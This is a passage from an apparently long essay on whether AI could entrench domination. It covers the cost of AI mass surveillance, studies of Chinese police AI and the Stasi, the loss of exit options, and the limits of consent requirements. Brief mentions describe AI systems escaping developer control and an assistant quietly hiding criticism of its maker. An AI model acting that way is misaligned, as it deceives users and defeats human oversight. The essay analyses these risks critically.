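328 million ÷ 500,000 = 656 Enron collections a day

656 × $60 to $100 ≈ $39,000 to $66,000 a day

or about $14 million to $24 million a year. That is between 90 cents and $1.50 per inhabitant at the prices of May 2025, and the cost of a given level of AI has fallen steeply since then.

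Cheap models miss some sensitive information. In the same experiment, only one model could reliably work out a particular sensitive fact about an employee from hints scattered across all his emails, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $5,000 per collection, reading everyone's messages would cost about $1.2 billion a year. But a government could use a cheap model to pick out the 1% of people who seem most suspicious and run the better model only on their messages, for about $12 million a year.

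These figures cover only reading the messages. The government would first have to obtain them, which is difficult if people encrypt them and it can't get into their phones. It would also need people or machines to make the arrests. On the other hand, the figures leave out one of AI's main attractions for a dictator, which is that it reduces the need for people who might warn a friend or change sides, as any of the Stasi's 280,000 employees and informers might have done.

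### Evidence from China and East Germany

Chinese police have bought facial-recognition systems on a large scale. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these purchases reduce unrest. It compared news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with data on almost 3 million government contracts. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

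It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest, because police buy most of it in places that already have unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside anyone's control. They found that the weather had less effect on unrest in places where the police had already bought a lot of AI. One extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools suppressed unrest. The second result is evidence that the police systems themselves made the difference and not, for example, better local government. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later.

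The main estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. A fall in protests might mean that people are more contented, or only that they are hiding their discontent better, in which case a revolt could still come suddenly. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

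Surveillance might still strengthen itself over time. Companies that won police contracts in high-unrest areas had produced about 49% more software two years later, including software for ordinary customers, so repression helped to pay for better AI. But the data cover only seven years in China, whose government was never close to falling, so they can't show that AI makes a regime permanent. Beraja and colleagues themselves do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

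Evidence from East Germany covers a longer period. The share of informers in the population varied a lot between districts, partly because some local Stasi chiefs were more zealous than others, while the government in East Berlin decided nearly everything else centrally. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) therefore compares people who lived on opposite sides of district borders just before the Wall fell. In the average county, 0.38% of inhabitants were active informers, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points.

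People from places with one standard deviation more Stasi informers later earned €84 a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. In surveys from 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone, their trust in strangers was a tenth of a standard deviation lower. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote.

This is evidence that surveillance does lasting damage, but not that it makes a regime last. All these counties had the same government, which fell everywhere at once, so comparing them can't show whether more informers would have kept it in power. But strangers have to trust one another to build an opposition, so one regime's spying may leave people less able to resist the next.

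More recent work shows that surveillance tools have become widely available. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* describes how OpenAI banned accounts whose users had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media and to draft promotional material about passing the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, and that democracies are expanding surveillance too. Neither paper measures whether any of this reduces protest or how long it could keep a government in power.

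### When cheap weapons might make surveillance necessary

A serious argument for mass surveillance comes from "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), in which Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are not quite black, because they need uranium or plutonium, and only a large organisation can produce enough of either. But nobody knew in advance that they would be so hard to make. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery, large cities might not have survived the twentieth century.

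*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists biological weapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that very fast technological progress might bring. Bostrom argues that if such a weapon became easy to make, civilisation would probably not survive without extremely effective policing. He describes an extreme version of this policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be building a weapon.

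The policing would have to be extraordinarily good. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

| Chance of stopping each attempt | Average number of successful attacks | Chance of stopping all 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99% |

If one attack could end civilisation, only the result in the last row would be good enough, and it's hard to see how the police could achieve it without watching nearly everyone nearly all the time. If an attack killed a million people instead, reducing 8,000 attacks to eight would be an enormous achievement, and surveillance that was less intrusive might be worth having.

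Bostrom does not claim to know that there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, and he accepts that surveillance on the scale needed to guard against one could help a despot. But his argument shows that refusing all surveillance could also be disastrous, at least if highly destructive weapons become cheap before anyone has found a defence against them.

### Whoever controls the cameras

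Surveillance that can find someone building a weapon can also find someone planning a labor strike. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that a dominant institution with enough loyal AI could cheaply watch anyone who might threaten it. To stay in power, the institution might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its control. The same surveillance could enforce both a ban on the weapons, which would protect everyone, and a ban on rivals, which would protect the rulers.

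The people who set up such a system may have good intentions. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion in their population registers for routine administration. The German occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the country.

A surveillance system also has to stay out of the wrong hands for as long as the weapons remain a threat. If the chance of someone capturing it were 0.5% a year, the chance within a century would be about 39%. Whoever captured it could then use it to find anyone trying to take it back.

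Several proposals would make such a system less useful to a tyrant. Governments could watch dangerous materials instead of people. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether a customer has ordered genes from a deadly virus. Software can also check for one thing without revealing anything else, much as a sniffer dog can detect explosives without anyone opening the bag. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues called this approach "structured transparency" in 2020. To see a recording, officials might need a warrant, or the agreement of several independent bodies that each hold part of the key needed to decrypt it. The writer David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that citizens be able to watch officials as closely as officials watch them.

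Checking DNA orders is the safest of these proposals, because a dictator could learn almost nothing about who wants to overthrow him from a list of people who tried to buy virus genes, but it would not help against a weapon made from everyday materials. Software that answers only one question protects less against a tyrant, because whoever controls it can change the question. A scanner that looks for viruses in every home might need only an update to look for leaflets. Warrants and divided keys work only while courts and other independent bodies can enforce them. They could make it harder to seize power, but they would do little against someone who already had an obedient army. Watching officials also helps only if citizens can act on what they see.

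A regime might need surveillance only temporarily. If its rulers eventually designed a loyal population, as MacAskill imagines, they could stop monitoring it. Surveillance would then matter most between the seizure of power and the first loyal generation.

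## Exit: what the option to leave protects and how it is lost

Exit means leaving a relationship, a state or a technological order for a tolerable alternative. People who can neither vote their rulers out nor overthrow them may still be able to leave. Premise 5 of the argument is that after some technological transitions they couldn't.

### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the classic book on the subject, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Parents who dislike a school can exit by sending their children to another one, or they can use voice, which means trying to change an arrangement from within by protest, voting or bargaining. Hirschman thought economists paid too little attention to voice and political scientists too little to exit.

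Taylor's *Exit Left* (2016) makes a similar complaint about philosophers who write on domination. In Pettit's example, Andrea controls Bob's use of her key by giving him instructions. Taylor points out that she could instead choose among many people who offered to look after keys, and drop anyone who did it badly. A credible threat to leave may be enough. If a husband knows that his wife can get a divorce, find work and live somewhere safe, he has a reason to listen to her even if she never mentions leaving. The Niskanen Center's *Commercial Republicanism* quotes Adam Smith's observation of the same advantage in trade, that a tradesman with a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them.

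Taylor adds that exit restrains power only if the law allows it, people can afford it and it costs the powerful something.

The philosopher Robert Nozick built a political ideal on exit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine that anyone could create a community by thinking of it, but its inhabitants could do the same and move out. A man who invented a world with himself as tyrant would soon be alone there. Nozick thought the closest real equivalent was a framework in which people could set up communities of every kind, including very strict ones, and leave any of them. He admitted that moving is expensive in real life and that people may not know what other communities are like. He also wanted a central authority to stop communities from imprisoning their members, but it is unclear how anyone would leave that authority.

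Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He would tolerate even oppressive communities as long as their members were free to leave, and he thinks people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by doing so. Susan Moller Okin objected that girls who marry early and get little schooling may most need to leave but be least able to. Her objection is decisive if the purpose of exit is to restrain power. Even if such a girl is free to leave in Kukathas's sense, her exit cost, in Lovett's terms, is so high that her family know she won't go, so they have no reason to treat her better.

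### How much a ruler can take

Suppose a farmer produces goods worth 100 a year. In the country next door she could keep 70, but moving would cost her the equivalent of 10 a year, because she would lose her house and friends and have to learn a new language. Leaving is therefore worth 60 to her. If her ruler takes 40, she keeps 60 and is just willing to stay. If he takes 41, she goes and he gets nothing. In general,

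most the ruler can take = what she produces − (what she could keep elsewhere − her exit cost)

With an exit cost of 10, the most the ruler can take is 100 − (70 − 10) = 40. With an exit cost of 25, it is 100 − (70 − 25) = 55. If she can't leave at all, the formula no longer applies, and only the danger of revolt and the amount she needs to survive limit what the ruler can take.

| Situation | Most the ruler can take | What she keeps |
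|---|---|---|
| Leaving costs 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Leaving costs 25 | 55 | 45 |
| She can't leave, but people revolt if they keep less than 35 | 65 | 35 |
| She can neither leave nor revolt, and needs 20 to survive | 80 | 20 |

On Pettit's view the farmer is worse off as soon as the limit rises, even if a kind ruler leaves her taxes the same.

Her position also depends on how other rulers behave. If the ruler next door raised his taxes until she could keep only 50 there, her own ruler could take 60. A world government would leave her with nowhere to move, however cheap travel became.

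Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) developed a fuller model of this kind in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. Schoppa (2022) explains in *Taking Voice Seriously* that the government in their model gives way only if it needs the citizen to stay. Suppose machines could produce the farmer's 100 without her. She could still escape her ruler by leaving and living on 60, but he would lose nothing if she left, so her threat to leave would no longer give him a reason to treat her well. Other countries might not need her labour either, and could refuse to let her in.

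### Open land and early states

Anthropologists have described societies in which people regularly deal with quarrels by moving away. Hirschman (1978) collected several examples in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, including two from central Brazil. Among the Nambikuara, families left a chief who was too demanding or kept too many women for himself, and joined a band they thought was better run. Among the Kayapó, whoever lost a formal fight had to leave the village. Hirschman thought such easy exit helped prevent large states from forming. He also noted that these societies were no match for the centralised states that arose elsewhere.

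In 1970 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that early states formed where people could not move away. Farmers on the coast of Peru lived in narrow valleys surrounded by desert, mountains and sea. When villages fought over land, the losers had nowhere to go, so they stayed and paid tribute to the winners. In the Amazon basin, the losers could clear another patch of forest, and villages remained independent.

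Critics have replied that the Nile valley seems to have had spare land when the first kings united Egypt, so a shortage of land can't be the whole explanation. But a lack of exits may help states last, even if it doesn't create them. Laura Mayoral and Ola Olsson used climate records covering almost two thousand years to compare conditions in the Nile valley with those in the land around it. They found that Egyptian rulers tended to stay in power longer when the surrounding land had less to offer than the valley. This evidence matters more for premise 5 than the debate about how states began.

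In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that many of the hill peoples of Southeast Asia and southern China are descended from people who fled taxes, slavery and conscription in the valley kingdoms. In his account, the hills were a refuge for many centuries. Armies had trouble reaching them, and tax collectors couldn't easily find or carry away root crops that stayed in the ground until someone needed them.

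The historian Victor Lieberman doubted that as many people had fled to the hills as Scott claimed. He pointed out that people in the interior of Borneo lived in similar ways without a powerful kingdom nearby to escape from. Scott may well have attributed too much of highland culture to the wish to avoid states. But by Scott's own account, the hills have been losing their ability to protect people since about 1950, as roads, telephones and helicopters have made them easier to reach. Drones that can search forests for long periods would make hiding there harder still.

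Empty land can also lead rulers to stop people from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work can't all exist together. If land is free, peasants would rather farm for themselves than for a landlord, so a landlord can live off them only if they aren't allowed to leave. After Russia conquered the Volga region in the 1550s, many peasants moved there from the centre of the country. The government relied for its cavalry on landowners, who needed the peasants' labour, so it gradually restricted the peasants' right to move. A law of 1649 bound them to their landlords permanently.

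Domar realised that his theory didn't fit England, where serfdom declined after the Black Death made labour scarce. Landlords there also wanted to keep their peasants, but they competed for workers and could not stop them from moving. Later evidence supports a weaker version of the theory. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie studied 11,349 villages in Bohemia in 1757, all under the same system of serfdom, and found that landlords generally used more forced labour where land was more plentiful relative to people.

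Hirschman concluded that open land can produce either a stateless society or a very coercive one. The outcome depends on whether rulers can stop people from leaving, and technology has made stopping them much easier.

### The Berlin Wall

Between 1949 and August 1961, about 2.7 million people moved from East to West Germany, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Fluchtbewegung (1950-1963)*. The same collection's *Deutsch-deutsche Übersiedlungsstatistik (1961–1990)* gives totals of 199,188 for 1960 and 207,026 for 1961, the year East Germany built the Berlin Wall. The total fell by about 90% in 1962, to 21,365. The collection's *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* puts the number of people who got through the border defences at 5,761 in 1962 and only 160 in 1985.

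East Germany could have responded differently to emigration, as Ireland did. Ireland was losing about 15 people per thousand each year in the late 1950s, as Hirschman notes, while East Germany lost about 12 per thousand in 1960. Both governments saw exit as a threat, but Irish voters, unlike East Germans, could remove their government. Emigration became an election issue in Ireland, and in 1958 the government adopted a plan to develop the economy so that people would want to stay. Emigration then fell, although Hirschman says this might have been partly because Britain's economy was doing worse.

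The Berlin Wall let the East German government demand more from its people. The government introduced conscription in January 1962, five months after closing the border. While the border was open, young men who didn't want to serve could have taken a train to West Berlin.

But the government did not take everything it could. Living standards rose in the 1960s, and the regime was somewhat less harsh for a few years. Last's *After the 'Socialist Spring'*, a history of East German farming, argues that the Wall led many more people to reconsider their future in the country and take part in its institutions, which helped sustain the dictatorship. They may have been making the best of a situation they could no longer escape, so their cooperation is weak evidence of consent.

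After 1961, East Germany gave exit permits mainly to pensioners, whose work it no longer needed. In the 1980s, it increasingly used emigration to get rid of critics. It also let West Germany buy the release of more than 31,000 political prisoners between 1964 and 1989. A ruler whose machines did all the work might let everyone leave as readily as East Germany let pensioners leave, provided they couldn't become a threat from outside.

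### Exit bans and the pursuit of exiles

North Korea tightened its already strict border controls during the Covid pandemic. In 2019, 1,047 North Koreans reached South Korea. Only 63 did in 2021, and still only 236 in 2024.

Other governments stop particular people from leaving. Chinese authorities impose exit bans on activists, relatives of fugitives and people involved in business disputes, some of whom find out only when they try to board a plane. In July 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended employees' travel to China after one of its bankers could not leave. A selective ban does much less damage to trade than a closed border. It can also silence people who have already left, if they fear for relatives who can't follow.

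Exiles may not be safe even if their families get out. The research organisation Freedom House recorded 1,219 physical attacks, abductions, deportations and similar acts by 48 governments against people abroad between 2014 and 2024. In 2021 Belarus forced a passenger plane flying from Greece to Lithuania to land in Minsk, where police arrested a dissident journalist on board. Two years later, it stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so exiles had to choose between going back and living without valid papers.

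These methods are still expensive, and states don't use them on most exiles. AI could make it much cheaper to find exiles and read what they write, as it does for people at home. But to arrest someone in another country, a state still needs that country's help or must risk conflict with it. Exiles are therefore safest when some states are strong enough to protect them, and they would lose that protection if a single state or company dominated the world.

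### Refusing a technology

A person can emigrate to escape a government, but not to escape a technology that every country has adopted. She might instead stay and refuse to use it, but that is a real option only if she can live without it.

India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, shows how hard it can be to opt out of a technology. Living in India does not oblige anyone to enrol, but many states required a fingerprint check to receive subsidised food. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied an experiment in the state of Jharkhand, where the government introduced the checks in some areas before others. They found that households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration cards lost about 10% of their benefits on average. The police would not have forced anyone to provide fingerprints, but a family that relied on subsidised food could refuse to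 enrol only by giving up that food.

AI could become hard to avoid without any government planning it. Suppose a bookkeeper named Mara refuses to use AI or let it make decisions about her. Her bank uses AI to check every payment, and her landlord accepts only bank transfers. Employers expect bookkeepers to supervise a team of AI agents, and the local clinic uses AI to decide who sees a doctor. They may all have good commercial or medical reasons, and none of them wants to control her. She is still legally free to refuse, but she can't have a job, a home or a doctor unless she accepts AI.

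Other people's free choices can make it harder to refuse a technology. Suppose a bank branch with human staff has 1,000 customers and needs 500 to stay open. If 5% of the remaining customers switch to an AI service each year, the branch closes after 14 years, and the 488 people who still want it lose it. They never agreed to this, and the people who switched may not have thought about them. The pressure to get a brain implant because rivals have one works in much the same way, except that the bank's customers can lose their branch without competing with anyone.

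Governments can keep alternatives available. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. If Mara's canton enforced such a right, public offices would have to deal with her in person, although she might still struggle to find a private employer. Keeping human staff for a small number of people would be expensive, so taxpayers would have to decide how much to pay.

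Refusing to use a technology doesn't free anyone from the people who control it. The Amish avoid many modern machines but still live under U.S. law, and in 1972 they needed the Supreme Court's permission to take their children out of school at 14. A village without AI would be in the same position if the national army ran on AI. Its people could live as they liked only as long as the army's commander let them, so on Pettit's definition he would dominate them as much as he dominated people in the city.

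### Departure to space

If one power controlled the whole earth, people might hope to leave it. In 2009 the investor Peter Thiel wrote that people who wanted to escape politics should look to cyberspace, the ocean and outer space. The terms of service for Starlink, the satellite internet business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, have described Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on earth has authority. International law doesn't support this, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and supervise what their citizens do in space.

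A ruler with no rivals on earth would also have a strong reason to stop people from leaving. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, settlers beyond the ruler's reach could build a civilisation of their own and eventually become strong enough to threaten him. He wouldn't need to worry if he had already claimed everything settlers could reach. Preventing departures should be fairly easy at first, because a rocket launch is harder to hide than refugees crossing a forest at night, and the rocket needs a factory, fuel and a launch site.

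People might escape if they left before such a ruler existed. If many independent groups set off in different directions, it could become permanently impossible to bring them under one authority. *AGI and Lock-in* counts this as a lock-in event too. But leaving would help very few of the people alive at the time. At 1,000 people a day, moving 8 billion people by rocket would take almost 22,000 years, even if no more were born.

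People who left Earth might not be free where they settled. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued for years that settlements in space would be especially prone to tyranny. On the moon or Mars, people would depend on machines for air, and whoever ran the machines could threaten to cut them off. Nobody could leave to start another settlement nearby without a great deal of equipment. Good opportunities to fly between Earth and Mars come only about every 26 months, and the authorities would probably control the spacecraft. They would also have a safety reason to watch everyone closely, since one person who damaged a wall could kill everyone else.

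In the farmer's case, a ruler who had closed the exits still had to leave her enough to survive. The ruler of a Martian settlement would control what people need to survive, and could use that control to punish a single rebel. Cockell doesn't think tyranny in space is inevitable. He suggests dividing up the production of air and other necessities so that no one person or group controls them. A large number of settlements with cheap travel between them might even resemble Nozick's framework. But the first settlements would be few and isolated, so people trying to escape domination could easily end up somewhere harder to leave than any country on earth.

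### Who benefits from exit, and who pays

Exit is most useful to people who can afford it. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, an early way of moving money on paper, because it let merchants hide their wealth or send it abroad, so kings would gain little by seizing property. Hirschman observes that the same mobility lets the rich resist fair taxes and social reforms by threatening to take their money out of the country. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its capital abroad.

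AI companies might gain a similar advantage. A company can copy a model to a data centre in another country in hours, while the people whose jobs it has replaced may wait years for a visa. A government that feared losing the company might give up rules its citizens wanted.

Taylor accepts that easier exit can harm the most vulnerable at first. If leaving a bad school becomes a little easier, the richest and most determined parents go, and the school loses the people who complained most effectively. If it becomes easy enough for everyone, poor parents can leave too, or threaten to. He therefore wants governments to help people leave, for example with relocation vouchers or a basic income. This argument is convincing for schools, jobs and cities, but much less so for countries, which Taylor himself says only large corporations and a global elite can leave easily. A basic income would also be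 a weak safeguard against a dominant ruler if that ruler paid it.

Exit can weaken voice in politics as well. Hirschman cites a study of Italy before the First World War which found that places with more emigration had fewer socialist voters. But in East Germany in 1989, exit and voice worked together. That year 343,854 people left the country, some of them through Hungary after it opened its border with Austria. Demonstrators chanted "We're staying here", which the government had reason to find more worrying than another departure. Hirschman (1993) revisited his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* because he had previously thought of exit and voice mainly as alternatives.

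In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), Pfaff tried to explain how emigration and protest affected each other. In an earlier comparison of East German counties, he and Hyojoung Kim had found that protest increased with emigration up to a point and then declined. People who stayed could see from the departures how many others were unhappy, but if too many left, there were fewer friends and colleagues to march with.

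Schoppa thinks people can be powerful even when they have no exit, because they then have to organise. If a government makes water five times as expensive, for example, people can't stop drinking it, so they may all protest at once. Citizens are weakest when leaving is too hard for most people but possible for some. Closing every exit could therefore make a ruler less safe, by leaving him with a larger and angrier opposition. But if he could detect organisers early and had an army that never changed sides, people without exits might not be able to turn their anger into power.

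A refuge could also endanger everyone outside it. If someone invented a cheap weapon that could destroy civilisation, as Bostrom fears, it would be risky to leave any community entirely unmonitored. Suppose each independent refuge had a 0.1% chance per year of building and using such a weapon. One refuge would create a risk of about 1% over ten years, while 100 of them would create a risk of about 63%. Adding refuges would give people more places to escape domination, but it would also increase the risk of a catastrophe that could kill them.

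Refuges could agree to let inspectors look only for particular weapons, much as countries let international inspectors visit their nuclear plants. This would intrude on them much less than an outside ruler would. But inspectors strong enough to enter any refuge by force would have some of the power that people had gone there to escape, so the refuges would need to be able to appoint and remove them.

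## Whether requiring consent would prevent entrenchment

If imposed transitions are more likely to lead to lasting domination, requiring consent might prevent entrenchment, in which people in power make themselves harder to remove. But people have often agreed to be dominated, and some of the largest gains in freedom came from changes that many people opposed.

### Voters and users who agreed

In February 2021, voters in El Salvador gave President Nayib Bukele's party two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional court. Their replacements let Bukele stand for a second consecutive term in 2024, which the constitution had forbidden, and he won about 85% of the vote. In 2025 the legislature abolished term limits. Voters had a strong reason to back him, because the murder rate had collapsed while his government jailed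 tens of thousands of suspected gang members.

Voters who change their minds may be unable to reverse their earlier choice. Venezuelans elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, approved his new constitution the next year, and voted in 2009 to end presidential term limits. In 2024, his successor, Nicolás Maduro, stayed in office even though tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that he had lost by a wide margin.

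Users can also become dependent on a technology they adopt voluntarily. Ukraine's army adopted Starlink after the Russian invasion of 2022 because nothing else worked as well. That September, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch the service on near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He may have had good reasons, but Ukraine had come to depend on his judgement during a war.

Many separate agreements can also produce an outcome nobody would have agreed to. Suppose 100 public agencies can each buy an AI system from the same company. The system is worth 10 points to the agency that buys it, but each sale makes the company harder to defy, a loss of 0.2 points for every agency. Each agency therefore gains 9.8 points from its own purchase. But if all 100 buy, each gains 10 points and loses 100 × 0.2 = 20, leaving it 10 points worse off than if none had bought. A single vote on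 all the purchases could have prevented this, so consent to a transition has to cover the whole transition.

### Freedom that others imposed

A rule requiring everyone's consent would have protected American slavery as long as one slaveholder objected. Slaveholders never agreed to abolition. The Union army defeated them, and the Thirteenth Amendment ended legal slavery in 1865.

A majority can consent to the domination of a minority, and the result of a majority vote depends on who may vote. Enslaved people made up 57% of South Carolina's population in 1860, so a vote of all its adults would probably have freed them, although its actual electorate would have voted to keep slavery. In Virginia they made up about 31%, and even a vote of all adults might have gone against them.

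Post-war Japan is a clearer case of imposed freedom. In February 1946, American occupation officials took about a week to draft a constitution that guaranteed free speech and equal rights for women. The Japanese parliament passed it, but could hardly have refused with a foreign army in the country and the press censored. Japan then left it unamended for more than 75 years.

Both changes took power away from people who had dominated others, and the Americans gave up control of Japan's government in 1952. If they had stayed, they might have dominated the country for much longer. But leaving can also be dangerous. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the American South in 1877, Southern states gradually took the vote from most of them.

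### What asking people can achieve

Consent is therefore neither necessary for freedom nor enough to protect it. It could still make lasting domination less likely. One reason to think so is that a group that acts without other people's agreement has shown that it does not need them. This is a reason to worry about such groups, but not to expect a consent requirement to restrain them, because a group that powerful could ignore it too.

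The better reason is that people can bargain when their agreement is needed. In 1628 Charles I of England needed money for his wars, and Parliament made him accept limits on taxation and imprisonment. The next year he dissolved Parliament and ruled without it for eleven years on money raised in other ways. He called it again in 1640 because he couldn't afford a war against the Scots. Parliament could make demands only while the king needed money it could withhold. Workers and soldiers would likewise have to set their conditions before machines replaced them.

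Asking for consent also takes time, which people can use to learn. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence that it was safe. While she waited, doctors in countries where it was already sold linked the drug to severe birth defects. But delay can also do harm. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) mentions the complaint that stricter American drug laws caused a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients.

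### When a technology produces its own approval

People might approve of a technology because it has changed what they want. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be good or bad for people, and they approve of good technologies 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. Their approval raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 75%. If bad technologies can change what people want, so that people approve of them 85% of the time, approval raises the chance to only 51%.

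AI can already change people's minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot relied mostly on accurate claims, so people had good reason to listen. But whoever runs a chatbot could have it argue for their own power. A regime that designed its successors could go further and create people who approved of it from birth.

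A change of mind can be legitimate. Children who learn to read are usually glad of it later, and few people would say their teachers manipulated them into feeling that way. One test is whether people would still approve if they knew exactly how they came to approve. People who learned to read generally would, but someone whose AI assistant had quietly hidden every criticism of its maker might not.

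Consent is most trustworthy if people give it before the technology can influence them and before they depend on it, but that is also when they know least about what it will do. A trial could reduce this problem if one region adopted a technology for five years while everyone else watched and then voted on whether to follow. The voters would have evidence of its effects, and using the technology would not have shaped their opinions. This works for a school tutor or a medical implant, but not for a superintelligence that could escape from the trial region.

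People giving consent also need to decide the main question, which for Lazar and Pascal was whether to build AGI at all. Anthropic instead helped convene about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the written principles that guide its model Claude. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, calls this sort of consultation little more than "market research", because the company decides what to do with the answers. The exercise may well have improved Claude, but suggesting changes to its principles doesn't amount to consenting to the building of AGI.

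### Who would stop the developers

A consent requirement has little effect unless someone can stop developers who ignore it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

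The worst way to implement a consent requirement might be to create a body strong enough to stop everyone. It would need to know where all the chips were, enter any data centre, and overpower a government that tried to keep it out. Its task would also grow as dangerous systems became cheaper to build. If the cost fell tenfold a year, a $1 billion project would cost $1 million after three years and $10,000 after five. The body would eventually have to watch nearly everybody instead of a few companies, and it would have the power that the requirement was supposed to prevent anyone from having.

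That doesn't make every ban a mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer will gain lasting unchecked power if nobody intervenes, and a ban would cut this to 5%. If the enforcers have a 10% chance of entrenching themselves, the total risk under the ban is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

so the ban is worth having. If their chance is above about 16%, it does more harm than good. Enforcers with a 1% chance of entrenching themselves each year would pass that limit in their eighteenth year, which is a reason to prefer short bans.

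### Stopping developers without a world ruler

States might watch one another instead. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026), compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and each gives up on it only if he stops trusting the others.

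Suppose two countries get 10 points each if both slow down. A country that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. Slowing down is then the better choice for a country that is more than 60% sure its rival will slow down too. Inspections could make both countries sure enough without an authority ruling over them.

A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles is a precedent. Under it, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and nobody could make either country stay.

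The comparison with a stag hunt also assumes that winning the race alone is worth less than slowing down together. Landemore and Tang think so because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. But if racing alone were worth 12 points, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did, just as Ana and Ben each did better by getting an implant. A government that hoped to turn its lead into lasting domination might see the race that way, so verification works best between governments that fear a catastrophe more than they want to dominate.

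Another reply is to give enforcers a narrow mandate. One example is a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, which Merchant (2026) criticises in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. The bill would let the US government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Officials could do little harm with such a narrow power. But they also couldn't use it against a company that took over a government without hurting anyone, so it wouldn't address most of the danger in premise 2.

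Several bodies could instead share authority. Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues propose checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems, which they treat as a fourth kind of actor. How well this works depends on the voting rule. Suppose three bodies must approve a new system, and a developer has a 10% chance of capturing each.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a captor can force approval | Chance that a captor can block everything |
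|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring consent from all three bodies makes sense for a launch that nobody could undo, since a wrongful delay does less lasting damage than a wrongful launch. However, the figures assume that the bodies are independent. If all three took advice from the same AI system, its owner might capture them together. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also assume a liberal democracy, where courts and legislatures already have some power of their own.

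### How the safeguards would fail

Approving a transition in stages is meant to let people stop before the dangerous step, but it fails if each stage makes the next harder to refuse. A country that has let one supplier's AI run its tax office, then its hospitals, then its ports might be unable to refuse when that supplier offers an automated army to protect them. Each vote should therefore include a tested plan for reversing that stage, and a stage without one should need the same larger majority as an irreversible change.

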